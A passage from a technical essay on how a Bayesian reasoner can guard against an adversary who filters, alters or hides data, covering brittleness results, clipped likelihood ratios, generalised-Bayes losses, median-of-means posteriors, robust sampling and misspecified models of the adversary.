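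Being free to choose when to stop helps the reasoner considerably. If they had to fix the number of tosses in advance, making one error rarer would make the other more common. With a fixed number, they would need about four times as many tosses to make both errors very rare in the coin example. Pan and colleagues find that the reasoner can also decide faster if the adversary doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

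### Bayesian brittleness

A set of adversaries can seem narrow and still allow almost any posterior. Suppose a reasoner receives a number between 1 and 1,000,000. All the numbers are equally likely under both hypotheses, T and F, so taken at face value, the number is not evidence for either. The reasoner allows for an adversary who interferes in at most one case in a million.

One such adversary replaces 271,828 with another number if T is true and otherwise does nothing. A reasoner who receives 271,828 from this adversary can be certain of F. If the adversary instead makes the replacement only when F is true, the reasoner can be certain of T. The posterior can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the same is true for any other number received.

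In this example, a stricter limit solves the problem. An adversary who may interfere in only one case in a billion can hide 271,828 just one time in a thousand. But no such limit works if the reasoner records a continuous measurement precisely enough.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove this for Bayesian models in general and call it brittleness. Two people whose models give nearly the same probability to every event can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions, however small the differences between their models.

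In one example, a reasoner wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single measurement, recorded as 1/2. Two models are identical except in a tiny window around 1/2, where the second makes the measurement a billion times less likely unless the distribution lies almost entirely near 1. Both models estimate the average at about 1/2 before the measurement. Afterwards, the first still gives 1/2, but the second gives almost 1.

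It doesn't help if the priors agree on some features of the distribution. Suppose every prior in the set makes the average equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and they differ only in the shape of the distribution. A bound from Owhadi and colleagues implies that a single measurement accurate to within a millionth can raise the estimate from 1/2 to 0.9 under some prior in the set. Fixing more features makes the bound weaker. If the priors also agree on the averages of the second to fifth powers, the bound gives 0.9 only for a measurement accurate to about 23 decimal places. But brittleness may appear at lower precision than the bound requires.

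A natural objection is that someone must tailor these priors to the data after seeing them. One of the *Comments on “When Bayesian Inference Shatters”?* gives the example of a person who asks God for a sign, generates a million random digits, and then constructs a prior under which exactly those digits are strong evidence for God. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes the result as an extreme case of dilation.

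The reply works against anyone who computes the range after seeing the data, but much less well against a reasoner who judges a rule in advance. An adversary who hides 271,828 has to pick that number beforehand, and it comes up only one time in a million.

In the coin example, suppose the contamination fraction is 10% and the reasoner sees 70 heads and 30 tails. If the adversary must treat every toss alike, the evidence for the 2/3 coin is between 23.4 and 48.9 bits. If the adversary can choose separately for each toss whether a false result is a head or a tail, the range widens to between 4.3 and 68 bits, because it now includes plans that happen to match the tosses. The 1/k guarantee for the clipped ratio's 23.4 bits still holds against all of these plans.

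Owhadi and colleagues also suggest asking how often two priors would lead to different posteriors across the possible data. They warn that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a tiny change in the prior can still determine whether the posterior converges to the truth. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, notes that brittleness depends on the class of priors and on how one measures robustness. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), brittleness doesn't seem to be mainly a fault of Bayesian methods, because it also holds more generally.

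### Limiting the distortion by a factor

Brittleness depends on models that make the observed data almost impossible under some hypotheses. Owhadi and colleagues consider excluding such models by requiring every possible distribution to give the full set of data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. The highest posterior odds are then α² times the highest prior odds. If the highest prior probability is 1/2, the highest posterior probability is 0.8 when α is 2, and 0.99 when α is 10, however many observations there are.

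They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. If α is 1, all the distributions make the data equally likely, so the posterior is perfectly stable but the reasoner can't learn. If α is large, the reasoner can learn, but the posterior can be almost anything.

The conflict is less severe if the limit applies only to the adversary. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, the probability of the report is within a factor α of the face-value probability of the data. The hypotheses can still make very different predictions, and the correct likelihood ratio is within a factor α² of the face-value one. If α is 2 and the data are worth 40 bits at face value, at least 38 bits remain.

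Such a limit is plausible when the adversary makes only one decision. For example, a company might have to publish either a trial's full record or nothing. If the reasoner believes the company would have published this record with a probability between 1/2 and 1 under either hypothesis, the company's choice to publish it can change the log-odds by at most one bit, even if the trial had thousands of patients.

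A limit on each observation constrains the posterior much less. If each observation's probability can vary by a factor of γ in either direction, the odds after n observations can change by a factor of γ²ⁿ. In Owhadi and colleagues' example, with γ = 1.01, the highest possible posterior probability rises from 1/2 to 0.88 after 100 observations. After 1,000, the highest possible posterior odds are more than 400 million to one.

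Even so, a reasoner can keep learning if γ is small enough. The adversary can remove at most 2 × log₂ γ bits per observation, which is less than the average evidence from a toss of the 1/3 coin when γ is below about 1.12.

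## Changing the update rule to limit the weight of each observation

Huber's clipped likelihood ratio protects a reasoner who is comparing two hypotheses. Many problems instead involve an unknown quantity that could take any value. Minsker and Yao (2022) point out in *Median of Means Principle for Bayesian Inference* that in such problems, one corrupted observation can still pull the posterior arbitrarily far from the truth under ordinary updating. Some statisticians therefore replace Bayes' rule with a rule that limits the weight of any one observation.

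Bayes' rule is so sensitive to unlikely observations because it works with the logarithm of a probability. A hypothesis that gave an observation almost no chance is penalised so heavily that the posterior moves to hypotheses that gave it more, even if they fit everything else badly. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, fitted a normal distribution to 1,000 simulated measurements, 99% of them from a standard normal distribution and 1% from a much wider one centred at 5. The ordinary posterior widened the fitted distribution to cover the 1%. The standard deviation that minimises KL divergence is 1.22, although 1 is right for nearly all the data.

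The alternative is to model the false values, which is difficult because an adversary can put them anywhere. *Bayesian Robustness* (Bhatia, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that averaging over every model of the outliers would generally take too much computation.

### Replacing the log-likelihood with another loss

Generalised Bayesian updating uses the formula

posterior of h ∝ prior of h × exp(-loss of h on the data)

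where the loss measures how badly h fits. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that other losses also give valid updates. Someone who wants to know only the median of a population, for example, can use the distance between each observation and the proposed median, without a model of the whole population.

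They derive the formula by treating the choice of a posterior q as a decision. A good q should put its weight on hypotheses with a low loss but stay close to the prior, so they minimise

average loss under q + KL divergence from q to the prior

This sum equals the KL divergence from q to the distribution in the formula, plus a constant. A KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are the same, so the formula gives the q that minimizes the sum.

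Bissiri and colleagues use KL divergence in the second term because they require that updating on one observation and then on another give the same posterior as updating on both together. They prove that, within a broad class of measures of distance from the prior, only KL divergence meets this requirement.

The choice of loss can cap the influence of an observation. In the earlier example, where the measurement has a mean of either 0 or 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an altered value of 78 counts for 112 bits under Bayes' rule. If the loss is instead the distance between the measurement and the proposed mean, the losses for the two means differ by at most 1, because the means are 1 apart, and the altered value counts for 1.44 bits.

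### The density-power loss

Jewson and colleagues keep the reasoner's model of the data and change only how the model's fit is scored. One of the losses they study is the density-power loss. If f(x | h) is the probability density of observation x under h, the loss is

loss = 1/(1 + α) × ∫ f(y | h)^(1 + α) dy - (1/α) × f(x | h)^α

where the integral runs over every value y that the observation could have had, and α is a positive number that the reasoner chooses. As α approaches zero, the update approaches Bayes' rule.

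The observation x appears only in the last term. If x is very improbable under h, that term is close to zero, whereas the log probability would be a large negative number. An observation that is improbable under every hypothesis therefore adds nearly the same loss to each and has almost no effect on the update.

In the measurement example, the integral is the same for both means, so it cancels. The table shows how much a measurement counts in favour of the mean of 1 when α is 0.5.

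| Measurement | Bayes' rule | Density-power loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 2 | 2.16 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 3 | 3.61 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 5 | 6.49 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 78 | 112 bits | 0 bits |

A measurement can count for at most about 0.75 bits, when its value is near 1.9. Huber's test would give the measurement of 78 the maximum weight it allows, but the density-power loss gives it no weight.

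An adversary who knows this will use values near 2, which look ordinary. Suppose the true mean is 0 and there are 100 measurements. Under Bayes' rule, an adversary who uses only values up to 3 has to replace about 17 measurements to cancel the evidence. With the density-power loss, they have to replace about 23, which is not far below the contamination fraction of about 28% at which no method can tell the two means apart. The improvement is much smaller than it is against an adversary who relies on one extreme value.

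The density-power loss can also help when nobody has tampered with the data but the model is wrong. Jewson and colleagues simulated 200 observations in which the noise varied far more than the model assumed, and estimated 20 coefficients. The average total squared error was 0.29 with Bayes' rule and 0.16 with the density-power loss.

### A game against an adversary who changes the losses

Husain and Knoblauch (2022), in *Adversarial Interpretation of Bayesian Inference*, show that ordinary and generalised posteriors are also the best strategy in a game. The reasoner chooses a posterior q, and an adversary adds an amount g(h) to the loss of each hypothesis. The prior determines what this costs the adversary. When the distance from the prior is KL divergence, the reasoner wants to minimise, and the adversary to maximise,

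average of loss(h) + g(h) under q - log of the average of exp(g(h)) under the prior

For a given q, the adversary does best by setting g(h) to log(q(h) / prior(h)), which penalises hypotheses that are more probable under the reasoner's q than under the prior. The adversary's net gain is then the KL divergence from q to the prior. The reasoner therefore faces the same problem that Bissiri and colleagues started from, and the generalised posterior solves it.

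Suppose the reasoner starts with even odds between the 1/3 and 2/3 coins and sees one head. The losses are 0.58 bits for the 2/3 coin and 1.58 bits for the 1/3 coin, and the posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The adversary's best reply adds 0.42 bits to the first loss and subtracts 0.58 bits from the second. Both losses are now 1 bit, so the reasoner can't gain by changing their beliefs.

Husain and Knoblauch conclude that Bayes-like procedures are adversarially robust. But their result also covers ordinary Bayes' rule, which one altered measurement can mislead without limit, so it can't be a reason to prefer another loss. The adversary in their game is penalized for changing the losses, while an adversary who alters data may be able to change them greatly with little effort. Turning 353 tails into heads in the 2,000 tosses changes each coin's loss by 353 bits, in opposite directions.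 In the game, changing the losses back would carry a penalty of 352 bits. Under the guarantee, the reasoner's loss on the clean data can grow by the same amount, which makes the guarantee useless in this case.

### Taking a median over blocks of data

Another way to limit each observation's influence is to split the data into blocks and take a median across them. In Minsker and Yao's version, an adversary replaces some observations with arbitrary values, which may depend on the rest of the data. The reasoner divides the observations into k blocks of equal size and, for each hypothesis, calculates the average log-likelihood in every block relative to a fixed reference hypothesis. They then take a smoothed median of the k averages, multiply it by the number of observations and use the result in place of the total log-likelihood.

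An altered observation can affect only the average of its own block. If fewer than half of the blocks contain one, the plain median lies between the lowest and highest clean averages, however extreme the false values are. Suppose the true mean is 0, and split 100 measurements into ten blocks of ten, one of which contains the measurement altered to 78. That block averages about 10 bits per measurement in favour of the wrong mean, while the other nine averages are scattered around 0.72 bits in favour of the right one. The median yields about 66 bits for the truth on average, compared with 72 from clean data under Bayes' rule. Applied to the altered data, Bayes' rule favours the wrong mean by about 40 bits.

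Minsker and Yao prove that the peak of their posterior stays within a bounded distance of the truth as long as the number of altered observations is below a fixed fraction of the number of blocks. The proof covers only the peak. On clean data, the whole posterior approaches the ordinary one as the data grow, so its intervals are as reliable as usual. The smoothing seems to matter here, because with a plain median and 1,000 simulated observations, the posterior was often lopsided or had several peaks.

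Using more blocks protects against more altered observations, but the result for clean data requires the number of blocks to grow more slowly than the number of observations in each. If 10,000 observations form 100 blocks of 100, an adversary can spoil half of the blocks by altering 50 observations, or 0.5% of the data. With a million observations in 1,000 blocks, the adversary needs to alter only 500, or 0.05%. The method is therefore suited to defending against an adversary who can alter a fairly small number of observations, not a fixed share of a growing dataset.

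The reasoner can also calculate a separate posterior for each block and take the median posterior, the distribution with the smallest total distance to all of them. A median can also limit the influence of lying sources in a network. If fewer than half of the sources lie, the median of the reported log-likelihood ratios falls between the lowest and highest honest reports. This protection ends when half of the sources lie, the same share at which the sensor network described earlier could learn nothing.

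### Sampling from a posterior close to the clean one

Bhatia and colleagues bound the distance between the whole posterior and the clean one under the standard contamination model, with contamination fraction ε. Their clean posterior uses only the observations that came from the true source, so it does not restore anything the adversary overwrote.

Their method changes a common algorithm for drawing samples from a posterior, the Langevin sampler. The sampler starts with some value θ for the unknown quantities and repeats the step

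new θ = θ + η × (slope of the log posterior at θ) + √(2η) × random noise

where η is a small step size. The slope pulls θ towards more probable values, and the noise keeps it moving. After many steps, θ visits each region about as often as the posterior says it should.

The slope is a sum with one term for each observation, so one altered observation can dominate it. Bhatia and colleagues replace the average of these terms with an estimate that resists outliers. With one unknown, the algorithm finds the shortest interval that contains a fraction (1 - ε)² of the terms, or 81% if ε is 10%, and discards the rest. With several unknowns, it uses a ball instead of an interval. It repeats this at every step, because an observation may be an outlier for some values of θ and not for others. The reasoner has to supply ε.

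The theorem measures error by the Wasserstein distance. Imagine one distribution as a pile of sand that somebody has to rearrange into the shape of the other. Among all the ways of doing this, take the one with the lowest average squared distance that the sand travels. The square root of that average is the Wasserstein distance. If two normal distributions have the same variance, it is simply the distance between their means. The bound has the form

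distance² ≤ error from the starting point + error from the step size + C × ε × log(d) / m²

where d is the number of unknown quantities, here at least two, and C depends on the clean data. The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and the second shrinks with the step size. The last term stays the same however long the sampler runs and however much data the reasoner collects. Bhatia and colleagues note that this kind of error is generally unavoidable when an adversary controls a fixed share of the data.

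The theorem requires the negative logarithm of the clean posterior to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. A posterior with two peaks fails this condition. In the bound, m is this minimum curvature divided by the number of observations. The slope of the negative logarithm must also change at a limited rate, and ε must be below a limit proportional to m² / log(d). For the mean of normally distributed data, ε can take any value below one half. For linear regression, the limit is stricter when the input variables vary much more in some directions than in others, because the adversary may alter the inputs too.

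A posterior can be very confident in a wrong answer even when its Wasserstein distance from the clean posterior is bounded. Suppose an adversary replaces 10% of 10,000 normal measurements, which have a standard deviation of 1, with very large values. This moves the median by about 0.14. A posterior centred there is only 0.14 from the clean one in Wasserstein distance, but its standard deviation is about 0.01, so the error is 14 standard deviations and the KL divergence is around 140 bits. With more data of the same kind, the KL divergence keeps growing while the Wasserstein distance does not. The guarantee is therefore useful to a reasoner who needs a roughly correct estimate, but of little use for deciding whether the mean is exactly zero.

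### Guarantees since 2019

Minsker and Yao's theorem requires the average loss to curve upwards only around the true value, not everywhere, so it also covers models that fail Bhatia and colleagues' conditions. But its guarantee against altered data covers only the peak of the posterior.

Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, study an adversary who may alter every observation, but only slightly. In their setting, a model predicts a number y from several inputs x, and the adversary may move each x by a distance of at most δ. The adversary can't change y. For coefficients θ, the largest prediction error that such an adversary can cause is

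|y - prediction| + δ × length of θ

They use the square of this worst-case error as the loss in the generalised update. The extra term favours small coefficients, because larger ones let a change in the input move the prediction further. If a coefficient is 2, for example, moving its input by 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.2.

They prove upper bounds, called certificates, on this robust posterior's average loss on new data, even when the adversary has altered the inputs. A certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the reasoner can compute it from the training data and some facts about how the data arise. It covers only the loss of the predictions and does not bound the distance from the clean posterior, so it gives no guarantee about the reasoner's beliefs about the coefficients.

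With δ set to 0.1, the robust posterior had a lower loss than the ordinary one on all seven real datasets tested when the adversary moved the inputs. The gains were small. On data about the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, the loss fell from 1.254 to 1.218. On unaltered inputs, the robust posterior did slightly worse on five datasets and slightly better on two.

### Why the coin defeats these rules

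In the coin example, every toss counts for one bit, so there are no outliers. The density-power loss with α at 0.5 reduces this to 0.69 bits, positive for heads and negative for tails. An adversary who hides every tail of the 1/3 coin then needs 58 heads instead of 40 to produce 40 bits for the wrong coin. That takes about 174 tosses instead of 120, but the adversary can still reach any odds by tossing longer.

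The new rule is equivalent to Bayes' rule for a reasoner who thinks the coins land heads with probabilities 0.38 and 0.62. This gives some protection against altered tosses. It has the same effect as Huber's clipping for a contamination fraction of about 7%, so it also provides the 1/k guarantee up to that fraction. But the reasoner doesn't account for missing tails.

Taking medians over blocks doesn't help either, because hiding tails distorts every block in the same way. If the adversary alters tosses instead, taking medians can make the reasoner more vulnerable. When the reasoner splits 2,000 tosses of the 1/3 coin into 20 blocks of 100, each block has about 33 bits of evidence for the truth. An adversary who knows the blocks can cancel the evidence in 11 of them by turning 17 tails into heads in each. These 187 changes bring the median to about zero, whereas cancelling the total evidence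 would take 333. The reasoner can prevent this by assigning tosses to blocks at random after receiving them.

An adversary can mislead robust rules by hiding data, even when the data are on an open-ended scale. Suppose that measurements have a true mean of 0 and the adversary hides all the negative ones. The remaining values look ordinary. On average, each counts for 0.43 bits in favour of a mean of 1 over a mean of 0 under Bayes' rule, and for 0.17 bits with the density-power loss. Repeating data can also mislead robust rules, since forty copies of a measurement of 2 count for 30 bits with that loss.

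A generalised posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on data like those the reasoner receives. If a few of these data are extreme, a bounded loss keeps the answer close to what the rest of the data support. If the adversary has selected all of them, the posterior will describe the selection. Changing the loss therefore works well against an adversary who can add or alter only a small share of the observations and relies on extreme values. It gives limited protection against one who uses many plausible false values, and none of these rules can recover what an adversary has hidden.

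### What the rules cost

A rule that gives less weight to surprising observations learns more slowly from clean data. To estimate a normal mean as precisely as Bayes' rule does, the density-power loss needs about 1% more data at α = 0.1, 19% more at α = 0.5 and 54% more at α = 1. Jewson and colleagues accept that their posteriors are wider when the model is right, but argue that a reasoner who suspects the model is wrong should be less certain than one who trusts it.

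Surprising observations can also be true. With ε at 10%, Bhatia and colleagues' trimming step keeps the shortest interval that holds 81% of the terms. If a coin really lands heads one time in ten, tails make up about 90% of the terms, so that interval contains only tails and the algorithm discards every head.

The reasoner also has to choose α, and Jewson and colleagues warn that this needs great care when each observation consists of many numbers. The probability density of such an observation is tiny even when nothing is wrong with it. For 100 independent standard normal numbers, it is typically about 10^-62. Setting α to 0.5 takes the square root of this density, which is still only about 10^-31, so the rule would ignore practically all of the data.

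The reasoner must also decide how to scale the loss, because doubling it makes the posterior more confident. Log-likelihoods have a natural scale, but other losses may not. Jewson and colleagues argue that the density-power loss needs no adjustment, since it comes from a standard divergence and a proper probability model. But unlike Bayes' rule, it gives results that depend on the units of measurement. If the reasoner records lengths in centimetres instead of metres, all the densities fall by a factor of 100, and with α at 0.5 every observation counts for a tenth as much.

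The most serious objection to loss-based updates is that the resulting numbers may not be posterior probabilities under any model of the data. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that a loss-based update is the same as conditioning on the data in some probability model only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data. For a loss to qualify, the sum of exp(-loss) over every possible observation must be finite and the same for all hypotheses.

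The distance loss passes this test. Updating with it is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve, so a reasoner can sometimes cap the influence of outliers without giving up Bayes' rule. The density-power loss fails for measurements on an open-ended scale because it levels off for extreme values, which makes the total infinite.

McAlinn and Takanashi regard a posterior that fails the test as a rule for choosing among actions at random rather than a set of beliefs. It can still be the best such rule for someone with suitable preferences, and it doesn't depend on the order of the data. But the usual arguments for treating posterior probabilities as betting odds no longer apply. The reasoner also can't use it to compare whole models by how well each predicted the data, because adding a constant to a model's loss changes its score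 in such a comparison without changing its posterior.

Jewson and colleagues disagree. They hold that the posterior expresses real beliefs about which parameter value fits best by the chosen standard, and that the reasoner should be willing to bet on them. They also point out that Bayes' rule loses its usual justification when every hypothesis is wrong, because the likelihood is then no longer the probability of the data given the parameter. Their reply gives some reason to doubt face-value updating, since an adversary who alters data makes all of the reasoner's hypotheses wrong about the shown data. It gives much less reason to doubt updating with a model that includes the adversary, because Bayes' rule keeps its justification if that model is good enough.

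## Whether an adversary can be modelled well enough

A model of the adversary can sometimes recover what the adversary has hidden, which changing the update rule can't do. For example, a buyer who knows that a seller shows the better of two tosses still learns which coin it is. In practice, buyers have to guess the selection rule and will usually get it slightly wrong. The case for modelling therefore depends on how wrong people's models tend to be and how much harm those errors do.

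### The cost of a wrong selection rule

Let P stand for probabilities under the correct selection rule and Q for probabilities under the rule the reasoner assumes, with the same prior in both. For any hypothesis h and report r, there are two ways to split the same log-ratio:

log [P(h, r) / Q(h, r)] = log [P(r | h) / Q(r | h)]

log [P(h, r) / Q(h, r)] = log [P(r) / Q(r)] + log [P(h | r) / Q(h | r)]

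The first line holds because the prior cancels. Now average both lines over hypotheses and reports, using the correct probabilities. Each average is a KL divergence, so

average divergence between posteriors = average divergence between predictions under each hypothesis - divergence between overall predictions

The last term is never negative, so on average the divergence from the correct posterior to the reasoner's posterior is at most the divergence between the two rules' predictions of the report.

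Suppose the seller always shows a head when the two tosses differ, but the buyer thinks the seller does so only 90% of the time. The buyer expects to see heads in 51% of rounds with the 1/3 coin and 84% with the 2/3 coin, but the correct figures are 56% and 89%. The average divergence between the buyer's predictions and the correct ones is 0.009 bits. At even prior odds, the average divergence between the buyer's posterior and the correct one after one round is only 0.002 bits.

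The bound is useless if the assumed rule gives zero probability to a report that can occur, because the divergence is then infinite. It also grows with every round, so it is weak for long streams of reports. In this example the growth is harmless because both rules eventually lead the buyer to the right coin, but a larger error in the assumed rule can lead the buyer to the wrong one.

### When suspicion misleads

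A buyer can make mistakes by suspecting the seller too much or too little. In this example, the seller shows the better of two tosses, but the buyer may assume a different number of tosses. The table gives the average evidence for the true coin in each round.

| Tosses the buyer assumes | Coin is the 2/3 coin | Coin is the 1/3 coin |
|---|---|---|
| One (face value) | +0.78 bits | -0.11 bits |
| Two (correct) | +0.38 bits | +0.51 bits |
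| Three | +0.07 bits | +1.08 bits |
| Four | -0.18 bits | +1.61 bits |

If the seller has the 2/3 coin, a buyer who assumes three tosses learns the truth, but very slowly. A buyer who assumes four has about 64 bits of evidence for the wrong coin after 360 rounds. This buyer takes each tail to mean that all four tosses landed tails, which counts for 4 bits against the 2/3 coin. The heads are frequent but provide too little evidence to offset the tails.

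Berk's 1966 theorem explains why the result flips. In the long run, a single observer who misunderstands how signals arise becomes certain of the hypothesis whose predicted frequencies have the smallest KL divergence from the actual ones. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) uses the theorem as a benchmark. Heads make up 89% of the seller's reports. A buyer who assumes four tosses expects 99% with the 2/3 coin and 80% with the 1/3 coin. Because 80% is the closer match, the buyer becomes certain of the 1/3 coin.

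The buyer expected about 4 tails in 360 rounds with one coin and about 71 with the other, and could notice that the actual count, about 40, fits neither. A buyer with a prior over the number of tosses would then shift towards two tosses and recover from the error.

But this recovery can be slow. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller might be showing the best of five tosses of the 1/3 coin. That would produce 87% heads, which is hard to distinguish from the actual 89%. Each round gives an average of only 0.003 bits of evidence for the true explanation over this one, so accumulating 40 bits takes about 14,000 rounds. A buyer who knew that the seller had two tosses would need about 105 rounds.

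### Why two nearly identical models can disagree forever

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask what happens when two people are almost certain how to interpret the evidence. Both see the same endless sequence of signals. They may start with different priors, and each knows the other's beliefs. Under each hypothesis, the signals are independent and have a fixed frequency, but neither person knows that frequency exactly, and each gives some probability density to every possible value.

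After enough signals, both know the actual frequency. For two hypotheses A and B, the posterior odds are then

odds of A = prior odds of A × density of that frequency under A / density of that frequency under B

In a worked version of one of their examples, two people read reports for and against a claim, and 76% of the reports are in favour. Ann is 99% sure that between 75.5% and 76.5% of reports will be on the correct side, and Bob is 99% sure that the figure is between 73.5% and 74.5%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all frequencies, to allow for the reports being uninformative. Ann's prior for the claim is 1/3 and Bob's is 2/3.

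The final frequency fits Ann's model, so she gets a likelihood ratio of about 9,900 and becomes nearly certain that the claim is true. Bob thinks a frequency of 76% is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so he concludes that the reports are uninformative and goes back to his prior of 2/3.

If the share in favour is 76% throughout, Bob gives the claim a probability of more than 99.9% after a thousand reports, because 76% still looks like a chance deviation from 74%. His probability drops to 80% by about 11,500 reports and is back to about 67% by 20,000. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a period of agreement can last arbitrarily long if the uncertainty is small enough.

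They also prove that each person becomes more certain of learning the truth as their own uncertainty shrinks. Yet for every model with known frequencies, there is a way to add a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty that makes both people nearly certain their beliefs will end up far apart. Each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

Not every small doubt has this effect. In one family of models, where the two people expect slightly different frequencies, the result depends on how fast the density falls away from the expected value. They end up agreeing if it falls as fast as a normal or exponential distribution, but not if it falls only as fast as a power of the distance, as in fat-tailed distributions such as the Pareto. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure of their own model. For example, a normal distribution with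 an unknown variance leads to the fat-tailed t-distribution.

A long run of favourable reports can make Bob less confident, because he may start to suspect that the source is biased. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a university president deciding on a promotion. A department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal might persuade her, and five would be better still, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt the chair's description of the journal.

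Confidence in one's own model of an adversary provides little assurance that another careful person would reach the same conclusion from the same reports. Ann and Bob both expect 76% of future reports to be favourable, but they disagree about the claim itself, which they can't settle from the reports without an assumption about how the source works.

### When the evidence is other people's opinions

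Ann's and Bob's models both allow for the truth, so neither can become certain of something false. Frick and colleagues study people whose model rules out the truth. Each person in a large population gets one private signal about an unknown quantity, such as a product's quality. In every later period, each person meets someone at random and sees which of two actions that person takes, for example whether they recommend the product. People's actions depend on their beliefs and tastes, and nobody learns from their own payoffs.

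In a model by Frick and colleagues, everyone has the same slightly wrong belief about how tastes vary and thinks everyone else shares it. If the belief were correct, almost everyone would learn the true quality. But for any true distribution of tastes and any quality level, there is an arbitrarily small error that makes almost everyone certain of that level, whatever the true quality is.

For example, suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. When everyone is sure that the quality is q, the share of people who recommend the product is 20% + 60% × q. People believe the share is 19% + 62% × q, which is never off by more than one percentage point. Suppose the true quality is 0.9 and everyone currently believes this. Then 74% recommend the product, but people expected 74.8%, so they infer a quality of about 0.89. This slightly lower estimate reduces the number of recommendations, so they lower it again.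 They stop only when the expected and actual shares agree, which happens at an estimate of 0.5. If the true quality is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.5 for the same reason.

The true quality doesn't appear in either formula. It affects the private signals at the start, but over time these count for less and less compared with what people see others do. Frick and colleagues call this decoupling. By contrast, when an observer keeps receiving signals directly from the world, Berk's theorem implies that a small enough error leads to only a small error in the final belief.

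Misjudging the number of fake recommendations can be even worse. Suppose that, at every quality level, one more person in a hundred recommends the product than readers expect. No estimate of quality then matches what they see, so readers keep raising their estimate until it reaches the top of the scale. An adversary could benefit from this by planting a few fake reviews that readers don't correct for.

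The damage from an error depends on how finely people distinguish between levels of quality. Frick and colleagues show that with a finite number of levels, people still learn the truth if their error is below some threshold. That threshold shrinks to zero as the number of levels grows, so a coarse question such as "good or bad?" is safer than a precise one.

Asking other people how to interpret the evidence can also mislead. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) study a network whose members share both their beliefs and their views on what each hypothesis predicts. The members don't use Bayes' rule, and they revise these views through conversation, without checking them against the data. Their views converge under the influence of the most influential members, which can make everyone confident of a hypothesis they would have rejected had they shared only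 their beliefs.

### Demski's argument that a fully general model is impossible

A reasoner might try to avoid wrong models by considering every adversary a computer could simulate. Abram Demski argues that this conflicts with other modest requirements. He considers a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, and claims that the listener can't have all four of the following:

- a rich set of hypotheses, which gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a computer program could list
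- trust in the speaker's honesty, so that the listener is certain of any statement once the speaker has made it
- minimally consistent beliefs, meaning that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to at most 1
- computable beliefs, meaning that a program could work out the listener's probability for any statement

The speaker in this argument can leave things out but can't lie. Demski labels the claim "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gives only a proof sketch.

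The sketch uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list all of its theorems, so a listener with a rich set of hypotheses gives some probability to the hypothesis H that the speaker is doing this. If the speaker keeps stating theorems in the order H predicts, the probability of H can rise above 1/2.

Under H, the speaker is certain to eventually state any theorem they haven't reached yet, so the listener must assign a probability above 1/2 to the speaker stating it. Since the listener trusts the speaker, they must also assign the theorem itself a probability above 1/2. By minimal consistency, its negation then has a probability below 1/2.

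A program that computed the listener's beliefs could separate the theorems of arithmetic from the statements that arithmetic refutes, by checking which have a probability above 1/2. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so the listener's beliefs can't be computed.

The speaker doesn't have to be clever or complicated for this to happen. The listener may be able to predict the next statement easily by running the same program. The listener's difficulty is having to adjust their beliefs now for everything the speaker would eventually say. If they give H a probability of 60%, they must already give at least 60% to the millionth theorem on the list, even if it would take years to find out what that theorem is.

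One reader thought a listener could be more than 50% confident in H and still doubt a particular theorem. Demski replied that H is a hypothesis about what the speaker will say. If H has a probability above 1/2 and implies that the speaker will state the theorem, then the speaker will probably state it, and a listener who trusts the speaker can't consider the theorem improbable.

Another objection is that the problem comes from requiring the listener to work out all the consequences of an endless process immediately, and has little to do with filtered evidence. A related objection is that the honesty condition causes the problem, because "whatever the speaker ever says is true" covers an unlimited number of future statements. A narrower version of Demski's point still holds. The standard advice on filtered evidence is to reason about the process that chose it, and this can be impossible even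 when the process's next step is easy to predict.

Trusting the speaker less doesn't by itself remove the problem, because the sketch works as long as the listener assigns a probability above 1/2 to the speaker being honest and following H. A more promising approach is to stop requiring all the listener's beliefs to be consistent. The listener could learn to predict the speaker, and separately learn to answer questions the speaker has already answered, without working out everything the two imply together.

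The argument doesn't prevent an adversary from being modelled in most practical problems. A regulator who wants to know how a company chose among 2,000 patient records has a finite number of possible reports to consider, and can in principle compute their probabilities. But the argument rules out a completely general model of the adversary that always gives computable and consistent answers, so the regulator has to decide which adversaries to leave out.

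### Partisan news

In response to Demski, another writer gave a more everyday example. Two political camps each have many news sources, and some in each camp are reliable, but the reader doesn't know which ones or how many. A reader who comes to believe one camp's story will find most of its sources trustworthy and most of the other camp's untrustworthy, which in turn supports the story. The writer claimed that forming rational opinions in this situation is intractable and sometimes impossible.

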